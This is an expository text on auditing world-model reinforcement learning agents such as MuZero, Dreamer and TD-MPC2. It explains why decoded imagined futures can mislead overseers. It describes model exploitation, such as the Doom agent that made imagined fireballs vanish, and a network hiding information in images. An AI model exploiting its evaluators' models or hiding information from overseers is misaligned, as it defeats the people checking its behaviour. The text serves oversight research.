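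Errors grew as g ran further ahead. Decoded Go and Gomoku boards stayed clear for a few steps but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects deteriorated first. In a plot of whole games, the decoded board games stayed close to the real ones even when g ran from the opening position to the end. The decoded Atari games stayed close when g ran for five steps, the most it had run in training, but not when it ran from the start of the game.

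Board games are a favourable case, partly because they are visually simple. Nearly every stone on a Go board also matters to the result, so training on value and policy favours keeping it in the model's learned state. A warehouse contains many things that don't affect a robot's reward, so the same training does less to preserve them.

### Impossible positions in the tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were clear for ordinary positions but blurred for impossible ones, such as one where a player had put a stone on an occupied point and another where White completed five in a row after Black had already won.

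MuZero's search can include futures that cannot happen, because it checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, where it can consult the real game, and it doesn't stop when an imagined game ends. Instead, training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result after the end. In Gomoku, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. When White made five in a row after Black had already won, the network still predicted a win for Black. Nodes past the end of the game made up a larger share of the tree in larger searches and when the real game was nearly over. An auditor who inspects the tree just before a decisive move will therefore find many impossible futures, whose values contribute to the averages used to choose the move.

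These averages help explain how MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model. Suppose a move's true value is 0.5, and the search reaches four imagined positions below it with values of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Each is wrong by at least 0.2, yet their average is 0.5. Guei and colleagues found this pattern in Go, where single values became less accurate with each imagined step but averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction, but they stayed within bounds and the agent still played well.

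So a correct decision is poor evidence that the imagined trajectories behind it were correct. An auditor who checks only MuZero's moves may miss errors in those trajectories, and one who reads a single branch of the tree as a forecast may be badly misled. Averaging over many simulations doesn't always make up for the errors. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations, probably because the accumulated errors outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead.

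All these pictures come from agents that are not quite standard MuZero. The decoder was part of training from the start, so its loss shaped the encoder and the dynamics function as well as the decoder. The researchers' own tests suggest that this mattered. In Breakout, pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the consistency loss made them markedly clearer. Playing strength showed no clear trend across these settings. An agent can thus play equally well with much less readable latent states, and an ordinary MuZero, which has neither loss, may well be one. (A low weight also slows the decoder's own learning, so the poor pictures may not be entirely the latent state's fault.)

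### Asking what would have happened otherwise

An overseer who asks what would have happened if the agent had, say, turned left is usually asking about something the agent seldom does. A study by He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model can be used to answer such questions. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of actions, they added up the rewards the model predicted and compared the total with the rewards from the real environment. This comparison tests the model separately from the value function.

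When tested on the agents' own behaviour, the predictions were almost perfect over short horizons but got steadily worse over longer ones, even within the five or ten steps that training had covered. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The errors were larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to strengthen with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

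They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later. Search with such a model can fail to identify a good alternative, however long it runs.

The policy normally steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, so the search avoids its worst errors. He et al. removed that guidance by giving all actions equal priors, and replaced the value function with random play inside the model. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics.

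An overseer who asks about an unusual action removes the same guidance. The model will return a reward and a latent state for any action, in the same format and without warning that the action is far from its training data. If the latent state is decoded into a picture, blurring may hint at the problem, as it did in Gomoku. AlphaZero's rules don't have this weakness because they are as reliable for terrible moves as for good ones. With MuZero, an overseer would do better to try the alternative in a separate simulator, or to make sure that the agent has tried such actions during training.

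These experiments measured the model's errors in predicting reward, in small environments without randomness. They don't show how wrong the model is about other consequences. There is little reason to expect it to do better on consequences that training ignores, since the loss trains it to predict reward.

### How often the search changes the decision

Because MuZero plans at decision time, it would be natural to assume that its imagined futures determine its actions. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in most tasks they add little by the end of training. They let agents search during training and then made them act on the policy alone. On a scale where a randomly initialised agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, the median over eight tasks was 90.3:

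| Task | Score without search at test time |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
| Minipacman (a small maze game) | 96.8 |
| Cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (a simulated standing robot) | 87.7 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 55.5 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 32.6 |

Go and Acrobot are the clear exceptions. In Go, the agent won 72 percent of its games against a strong amateur program when it used search and 40 percent when it didn't. Elsewhere, search helped mostly during training, when it chose the actions that generated the data and supplied the targets for the policy. When the researchers limited search to a single step of look-ahead for both purposes, the median fell to 46.7.

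He and colleagues, by contrast, found that search gave substantially better results than the policy alone throughout training, in all three of their environments. The two studies share no tasks, and the task matters a great deal, as the Go and Acrobot results show. The stage of training probably matters too. Because the policy imitates the search, it lags behind while the agent is improving and catches up as improvement slows. Hamrick and colleagues compared scores at the end of long training runs, while He and colleagues compared them at many points during training and trained their Breakout agents with a setup from research on learning from limited data. He and colleagues suggest that the policies in the earlier study may already have been close to optimal, leaving search little to add.

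Part of their gain may also have come from the value function, which the full search uses at every new node, rather than from the world model. When they replaced the value function with random play, search still beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but no longer did in Breakout.

Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the true simulator to search with, and the median score rose by only about 2 percentage points, which further suggests that the dynamics function is not the only source of error. When they switched to breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn without guidance from the policy, performance collapsed even with the true simulator. This suggests that the value function has large errors for states the agent rarely visits. Even if the agent predicted the outcome of an unusual action perfectly, it would still estimate the value of that outcome poorly.

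An auditor can use MuZero's records to check whether search changed an action, by comparing the policy's highest-probability action at the root with the action that the search visited most. This is more direct than comparing scores, which can be similar even when the actions differ, because two different actions can be equally good. If the two actions differ, the search changed the top-ranked action, and the auditor can look in the tree for the reason. If they match, the agent would probably have done the same without the search, and the explanation lies in the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw signs of this in Atari, where MuZero played well with the policy alone and gained little beyond about 100 simulations. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training.

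### Losses that tie the latent state to the world

Several later variants add losses that the original MuZero lacks. EfficientZero (2021), which Ye and colleagues designed to learn from limited data, includes a consistency loss. In the same year, Scholz and colleagues tried combinations of consistency and reconstruction losses. Guei and colleagues list LightZero (2023) and *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) among the later works that adopted such losses as known improvements. These losses are mainly meant to improve learning, but they may also make the model's states easier to read.

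The effects on performance vary. De Vries and colleagues found no benefit from either loss in Cart Pole. In MountainCar, where rewards are rare, both sped up learning, and the consistency loss helped most. The consistency loss also brought the two paths through latent space closer together. One agent trained with it still solved the task with only one observation every 200 steps, though this was tested only once. When Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss in five of their tasks, final performance hardly changed, but performance began to rise sooner in four of them and the model became somewhat more accurate.

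A consistency loss helps an overseer by making imagined latent states resemble encoded ones, so a method of reading one kind is more likely to work on the other. It doesn't train the network to represent the trolley blocking the fire exit, because the encoder and the dynamics function can be consistent while both ignore it. A reconstruction loss does train the network to represent the trolley, provided the camera can see it. The strength of that training signal depends on how much of the picture the trolley fills, not on how much a blocked exit would matter in a fire.

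## Dreamer: trained on imagined futures, acting without them

Dreamer is a family of agents trained with a reconstruction loss, which the original MuZero lacks. In the standard versions, a decoder reconstructs the camera image from the latent state, so an overseer can watch the agent's imagined trajectories as video. However, Dreamer uses these trajectories only for background planning, which improves the policy during training, so the trained agent chooses its actions without looking ahead.

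The first Dreamer controlled simulated robots, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, and it was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

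### Six networks and three losses

DreamerV3's world model has six parts. At each time step t:

- The sequence model updates a memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder combines the memory with the current image xₜ: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
- The dynamics predictor guesses the encoder's output without the image: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
- The decoder redraws the image: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ).
- The reward predictor estimates the reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ).
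- The continuation predictor estimates whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0): ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

The sign ~ means that the software draws a sample from a probability distribution. The latent state sₜ consists of hₜ and zₜ. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together form the dynamics function, because they can produce the next latent state from an action without a new image.

Training minimises L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep, where

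L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and sg marks a term that training treats as fixed. The dynamics loss L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the encoding, and the representation loss L_rep moves the encoding towards the prediction, a tenth as strongly. Neither loss has any effect while the gap is below 1, so that the encoder doesn't discard everything to make the future easy to predict.

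Roughly, the encoder keeps a detail if doing so reduces the loss from reconstruction and the other predictions by more than the detail's unpredictability adds to the loss. The training incentive to keep a detail is weakest when it is small, hard to predict and irrelevant to reward.

Hafner and colleagues stopped different losses from shaping the latent states and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction loss, and much less on the reward and value losses. Dreamer's latent state is therefore more likely than MuZero's to represent the trolley beside the fire exit, provided the trolley takes up enough of the image.

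### One training cycle

Dreamer calls its policy the actor and its value function the critic. A training cycle goes as follows:

1. The actor plays in the real environment, and the software stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The software replays a stored stretch through the encoder and the sequence model, and adjusts the world model to reduce its losses.
3. From the resulting latent states, the actor chooses actions and the dynamics function produces the states that follow, up to a horizon of 16 steps. This happens entirely in latent space, without the decoder.
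4. The reward and continuation predictors and the critic score the imagined trajectory. Working back from the last step, where R_T = v_T, the software computes a return for each state:

   Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

   Here vₜ is the critic's estimate, γ is a discount of 0.997 per step, and λ sets how far the return relies on the imagined future rather than on the critic.
5. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to choose actions that beat the critic's estimate, by minimising

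   −Σₜ [ sg((Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH ]

   S is the typical spread of returns, and the small bonus ηH rewards randomness in the actor's choices so that it keeps exploring.

Suppose the warehouse robot turns into the cross-aisle in an imagined trajectory. The step has a reward of −1, the critic's estimate is 40, and the return from the next step is 60. With λ at 0.9 and, for simplicity, no discount, the return is −1 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 57. This is 17 above the critic's estimate, so the update makes the turn more likely in similar states. The update is the same even if the imagined aisle was empty only because the model never learned about the loading door.

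Each imagined trajectory lasts 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps per second, whereas an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. If every step gave the same reward, the first 16 steps would make up only about 5 percent of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. Even someone who watched every imagined trajectory from training would see almost nothing of the long-term consequences, which enter the calculation only as the critic's estimates.

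### What runs when the agent acts

The deployed agent needs only two parts of the world model, the encoder and the sequence model, which compute the latent state sₜ. The actor takes that state as input and samples an action from π(aₜ | sₜ). Engineers could delete the dynamics predictor, the decoder, the reward and continuation predictors and the critic without changing the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an overseer runs the full world model from the robot's current latent state, with the actor choosing the imagined actions, and decodes the result into video. The video shows the robot passing down an empty cross-aisle. This is not evidence that the robot turned because it expected the aisle to be empty. The video plays no part in choosing the action, just as a forecasting display added to an already trained robot would play no part.

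The action came from the latent state and the actor's weights, and those weights had been shaped by a very large number of imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 trains all its networks at the same time, so those trajectories came from earlier versions of the world model. A film from the final version may differ from any trajectory that trained the actor to turn.

Expectations may still affect the action implicitly. Training shapes hₜ so that the dynamics predictor can predict the next encoding from it, and the actor takes hₜ as input. The controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent similarly used the memory of a predictive network. But the film doesn't show which part of hₜ influenced the actor.

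The film is more useful as a forecast of the agent's behaviour, because the actor chooses the imagined actions. Developers can also build explanations on it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a second world model that runs backwards. But one film is not enough. Wong (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* that Dreamer learns a distribution of possible states but samples a single imagined trajectory from it. If the chance of meeting someone in the cross-aisle is 10 percent, nine films in ten will show it empty, and an overseer would need 29 films for a 95 percent chance of seeing a person at least once.

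The form of the latent state also matters. Wong gave a Dreamer agent continuous Gaussian latent states, like those in the first version of Dreamer, and had it flee from predators that switched at random between chasing and intercepting. The agent tended to freeze when the predators switched, which Wong attributes to the model averaging two incompatible futures into one that couldn't happen. DreamerV3's discrete codes can represent such alternatives separately.

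### Agents that do plan in latent space

PlaNet, the 2019 agent from which Dreamer inherited its latent dynamics, consults imagined futures while it acts. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, gives the general form of such planning, which is a search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward:

a*ₜ:ₜ₊H = argmax E[ Σₕ γʰ r(ŝₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ) ]

TD-MPC2, a more recent agent, also searches in latent space, and adds a learned value for what comes after the last imagined step. It has no decoder. According to *CausalDreamer* (2026), a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks.

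| Agent | Plans at decision time | Has a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | Yes | No |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No |
| DreamerV3 | No | Yes |

PlaNet is the only one of the four whose forecasts are both used to choose actions and viewable as pictures. An auditor can store TD-MPC2's imagined trajectories and know that they affected its choice of action, but the trajectories are lists of numbers.

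Those numbers may also be wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone. Performance held up where the dynamics were accurate but dropped sharply where they were poor, which was when the agent had learned from images to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The removed networks had evidently been compensating for the errors in the dynamics.

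### What the decoder leaves out

A small object contributes little to the reconstruction loss. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, and a ball might cover four of them. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, leaving out a white ball on a black background adds 4 to the total squared error. An error of 0.05 in every other pixel adds about 10. Training therefore penalizes a barely visible error across the background more than a missing ball.

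When Guei and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the ball in Breakout, MuZero's latent state probably still contained it. That inference is weaker for Dreamer, which learns its latent states mainly through reconstruction, so something missing from the reconstructed image may also be missing from the latent state.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, provide evidence for this. They removed DreamerV3's decoder and replaced the reconstruction loss with

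L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

C is a table of correlations between the encoded image and a linear projection of the latent state. The first term makes matching entries agree, and the second stops different entries from duplicating each other. Objects don't get more weight for covering more pixels. The new agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and did much better on five tasks where the researchers had shrunk the important objects. In one of these, they shrank a ball to a twelfth of its size. The agent also trained 1.59 times faster than the researchers' own version of Dreamer.

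Several other variants, including *MuDreamer* (2024) and NE-Dreamer, do not reconstruct images. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) explains that NE-Dreamer predicts the next encoded image instead. Removing the decoder can improve the latent state, but it also removes the easiest way for an overseer to inspect that state. Engineers could train a separate decoder afterwards without letting it affect the agent, though it might still omit small objects.

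The most direct evidence of missing objects in Dreamer's imagined futures comes from Pong. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five trained agents and let an independently trained policy play inside them. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, although the imagined futures had looked consistent under the agents' original policies. An overseer who watches only the agent's usual behaviour could therefore miss the fault.

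The problem goes beyond the decoder, though a decoder failure alone could explain the disappearing ball. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch inside DreamerV3's frozen model, using latent states rather than pictures. It scored −20.9 in the real game, where the minimum is −21, while the original agent scored −5.5. New policies also did worse than the originals in 23 of 26 Atari games. These results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern recurred in three other agents tested on the same games.

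An agent can apparently learn from a model this weak because training keeps correcting the model with new experience near the agent's current behaviour. DreamerV3 got worse when Lu and colleagues froze its world model partway through training and let the policy keep learning, which partly supports this explanation. A policy may also learn to exploit a model's errors. As with MuZero, forecasts of what the agent usually does deserve more trust than forecasts of unusual alternatives.

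Lu and colleagues then added a loss for the average error within the ball's pixels, so that the ball's small size no longer mattered. The ball stayed visible in DreamerV3's films, and the average score of policies that learned from the model's pictures rose from −19.2 to −13.4. An overseer could add a similar loss for fire exits. But someone must name the object in advance and mark it in the training images, so the method can't protect against hazards that nobody thought of.

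### What the decoder adds

A decoder can also draw things that the latent state doesn't contain. If a fire extinguisher hangs in the same place in every training image, the decoder can store it in its weights and draw it every time, even if the encoder doesn't record it. The decoded picture may then still show the extinguisher after somebody removes it.

*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026), a modified Dreamer, does something similar by design. To keep irrelevant backgrounds out of the latent state, it sends the dynamics function only the parts of the image that are predictable or respond to the agent's actions. The rest goes straight to the decoder through a separate channel, which the agent doesn't use in imagined trajectories. The reconstructed image looks complete, but much of what it shows never reaches the part of the latent state that the policy reads.

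An older result shows the opposite problem, in which a picture looks complete but doesn't visibly show everything a network has encoded. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu and colleagues studied a network that learned to translate images from one style to another and back. The network hid details of the original in the translated image, in a signal too faint for people to notice, and used them to restore the original. Dreamer's training doesn't reward this, because the agent never has to recover its latent state from a decoded picture. The agent also has no need to hide information in pictures, since the policy can read it directly from hₜ and zₜ, whether or not the decoder draws it.

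### Testing the latent states directly

Probes avoid some of the decoder's problems, because each one looks for a single fact, however few pixels it occupies. Zhang and colleagues used them on a simple environment in which the agent's actions change an object's colour, shape and size, while its position and the video behind it change at random. DreamerV3's encoded state contained the position almost perfectly, although it was useless for prediction. The object's shape was readable at first but largely lost after 15 imagined steps. StarWM kept the shape, colour and size almost perfectly. A fact that a probe finds in the current state may therefore be missing from the forecast.

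Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the forecast directly by comparing the latent states that the dynamics function predicts with those encoded from the real images, as de Vries and colleagues did with MuZero. A perfect match scores 100 percent. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, DreamerV3 scored 95 percent after ten steps if it received the exact positions and velocities, but 64 percent if it had to learn from images. Part of the difficulty is that a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

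High reward didn't imply a high score. The test used random actions, which may be harder to predict than the agent's own, but the environments were simple and free of randomness, conditions in which a good model should be easiest to learn. In a separate check with a simulator, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the dynamics and left the encoding perfect. Probes of the encoded state stayed perfectly accurate while the agent's performance fell, so an auditor needs to test both the encoding and the dynamics.

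More accurate learned dynamics seem possible. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model without rewards that reproduced its environments' true dynamics over long horizons, with less than a tenth as many parameters as DreamerV3.

Probes and forecast scores don't show what the actor responds to. To test this, Morihira and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured how much the policy changed. On a task with a tiny target, their agent depended sharply on the target, while the comparison agents responded to more diffuse areas. This method shows which parts of the image affect the policy, but not what the latent state means.

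Researchers can also edit a latent state and watch what follows. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses a small model of two colliding objects to examine whether a limited edit can put the model on a chosen alternative trajectory that its own dynamics then continue. If such an edit works, the dynamics must use the edited information.

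### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a much larger successor to DreamerV3, with 2 billion parameters. It learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. It obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent of 1,000 test episodes and an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29 percent. Like DreamerV3, it trains its policy on imagined trajectories and doesn't plan when it acts.

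It is trained in separate stages. An encoder and decoder first learn to compress and reconstruct video, often with much of each image missing, which teaches them to fill in plausible detail. A transformer then learns to predict the compressed images that follow from each action. Finally, the policy and a value function learn from imagined trajectories while the transformer stays frozen.

The forecasts are good enough that a human player completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and the model keeps a scene consistent for only 9.6 seconds.

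In DreamerV3, the decoder and the actor read the same latent state. In Dreamer 4, the decoder reads the compressed image, while the policy reads a separate vector that the transformer computes from the images, past actions and the current task. The decoder can't turn that vector into a picture, so its pictures show less directly what determines the action. However, the transformer is designed so that the task can affect its forecasts only by changing the agent's actions.

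Because Dreamer 4 gets no new experience during training, it can't correct its world model the way DreamerV3 does. Hafner and colleagues penalise the policy for moving too far from the human play it first learned to imitate, which probably helps keep the policy in situations the world model predicts well.

Unlike in DreamerV3, the separate stages mean that all of the imagined trajectories that train the final policy come from a single frozen world model, so engineers can save them and decode them later for an audit. For a warehouse robot trained this way, they could search the saved trajectories for people stepping out of the loading door. If they found none, they would know before deployment that the policy had never practised for that situation in imagination.

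## How agents exploit errors in their own models

A policy that trains inside a frozen world model, as Dreamer 4's does, has many chances to encounter the model's mistakes. Some of those mistakes make bad actions look good, and training reinforces these actions like any others that score well. Researchers call it model exploitation when an agent's behaviour earns a high reward in the world model but a much lower one in the real environment. This can also happen within a single decision, when a planner picks the candidate plan with the highest predicted value. The agent can exploit an error without detecting it, because it only has to pick whatever scores highest.

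### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose the warehouse robot compares routes that would each really earn 50 points. Its world model predicts each route's value with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 points. The prediction for any given route is right on average, but the prediction for the route the planner picks is not:

| Routes compared | Average predicted value of the chosen route | Real value |
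|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 50 |

Real routes differ in value, so searching does help. If the true values of 100 routes also have a standard deviation of 5, the chosen route has a predicted value of about 68 and a true value of about 59, so half of its apparent advantage is real.

As with MuZero, errors also tend to be larger where the model has had little training data. Suppose 90 of the 100 routes use familiar aisles, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and the other 10 go through an annex the robot has hardly visited, where the standard deviation is 10. The true value of every route is still 50. The planner then picks a route through the annex about 97 percent of the time, with a predicted value of about 65.

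*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a merely good model does not rule this out. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

If an environment has finitely many states and actions, then in any continuous range of policies, some small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality. The only exceptions are when all the policies rank in the same order in the model and in reality, and the trivial case where all the policies are equally valuable in one or the other. The result holds even among near-optimal policies. It doesn't show that the reversals are large, or that training will find them.

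### Fireballs that never formed

The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent to play the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a model on them to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

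In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that, in some games, the imagined monsters never fired. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. This doesn't work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent's high score in the model had seemed to show that it had learned to play Doom. As in the racing game, the controller received the memory network's internal state, which here made the imagined game easier to manipulate.

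Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imagined game more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples the next latent state:

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the best imagined score did slightly worse in the real game than a policy that acts at random, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it hardly needed a trick. Raising the temperature makes the model's responses more random, which helps because a trick that depends on one precise response stops working when the response varies. Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from.

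The imagined scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the agents in the real game to find the best temperature. An overseer who watched only the imagined games at the lowest temperature would have seen the agent surviving in a room where nothing attacked it.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a model's predicted values can be from the real ones. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a model that has the same states and actions as the real environment, with rewards between 0 and 1. In every state, the model's expected reward may be off by at most ε_R. Its probabilities for the next state may be off by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences. For any policy, the predicted and real values then differ by at most

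ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. Because the horizon is squared in the second term, doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the possible error from the dynamics.

Lobel and Parr show that this formula overstates the error at long horizons, because it lets the model misplace more than all of the probability. They prove a tighter limit, which some pairs of environment and model reach exactly:

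1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Take a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1 percent of the probability on the wrong next states at every step, so that ε_T is 0.02:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The predicted value can be wrong by about 8 percent of the maximum at 10 steps and by half the maximum at 100 steps. The policy that is best in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by up to twice this bound.

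These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel, as they did when MuZero averaged over many imagined positions in Go. But they assume that the limit on one-step error holds in every state, which is demanding. Engineers usually measure a model's error on data from the agent's past behaviour, and optimisation can lead the agent to states that data doesn't cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version based on the model's error on its training data, which needs an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

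*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon from the tight bound. Within this horizon, the model can't rate one policy above another by more than a chosen margin when the other is actually better by more than that margin. For a margin of one unit of reward, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. If δ is 1 percent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of 333 steps, which would be within the safe horizon only if δ were below about 1 in 110,000.

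### The forecast an overseer sees

A planner chooses plans for their high predicted value, so the forecast it shows an overseer always looks good and is more likely than a typical forecast to come from a region where the model is unreliable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its camera. The model predicts a clear path, so the planner selects that path, and an overseer looking at the forecast would also see a clear path. If the planner rejects plans with a high predicted safety cost, the remaining plans will tend to be ones whose danger the model underestimates.

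People can still catch some errors if they are asked the right question. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two imagined routes through a maze. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. Someone asked which route does the task better may prefer the impossible one, but would probably reject it if asked which is more realistic. An overseer should therefore judge whether a forecast is plausible before judging whether its outcome is desirable. This check catches routes that pass through walls, but a forecast that understates the chance of someone stepping out of the loading door can look entirely realistic.

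An auditor can also compare the returns an agent's model predicts with the returns the agent gets. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did this on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step probably helped. Exploitation is therefore not always severe. This comparison reveals an error only after the agent has acted on it.

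An auditor could rescore the chosen plan with a second model before the agent acts. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's estimate for the route chosen from 100 equally good ones averages 50 points, compared with 62.5 from the first model.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Engineers can give an agent an ensemble of models of the same environment, usually trained with different random starting weights or samples of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.

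Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used an ensemble to penalise uncertain predictions. Like Dreamer 4, their method learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It replaces the predicted reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its real return. An overseer could then treat the forecast score as a guaranteed minimum. In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest spread that any member of the ensemble predicts for its own forecast, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no such guarantee.

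The tests used 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert 100. The penalty raised the average score from 23.5 to 36.7 and improved 11 of the 12 results. The score fell from 56.0 to 23.7 in the remaining case, a hopping robot with partly expert data. Results varied a lot between training runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the penalty for real robots.

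In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) dispute the usual explanation of why such penalties work. When they replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics, which should have been ideal, the methods failed completely on most tasks. With perfect dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. The failure came from the short imagined trajectories. Some states appeared only at the last step, so training used their estimated values as targets but never corrected those estimates. The policies then learned to reach the states with the most inflated values.

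In Sims and colleagues' runs with learned models, the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the real ones. Rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated values. An auditor who checked every imagined state and reward might have found little wrong, because the main error was in the value function. Sims and colleagues' method makes the value estimates more conservative and works with both learned and perfect dynamics.

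### Horizons and fresh data

The simulation lemma is a common argument for keeping imagined trajectories short, often under ten steps. But the shorter the trajectory, the more its score depends on the value function. Dreamer, for example, imagines 16 steps and relies on its value function to estimate the rewards after that.

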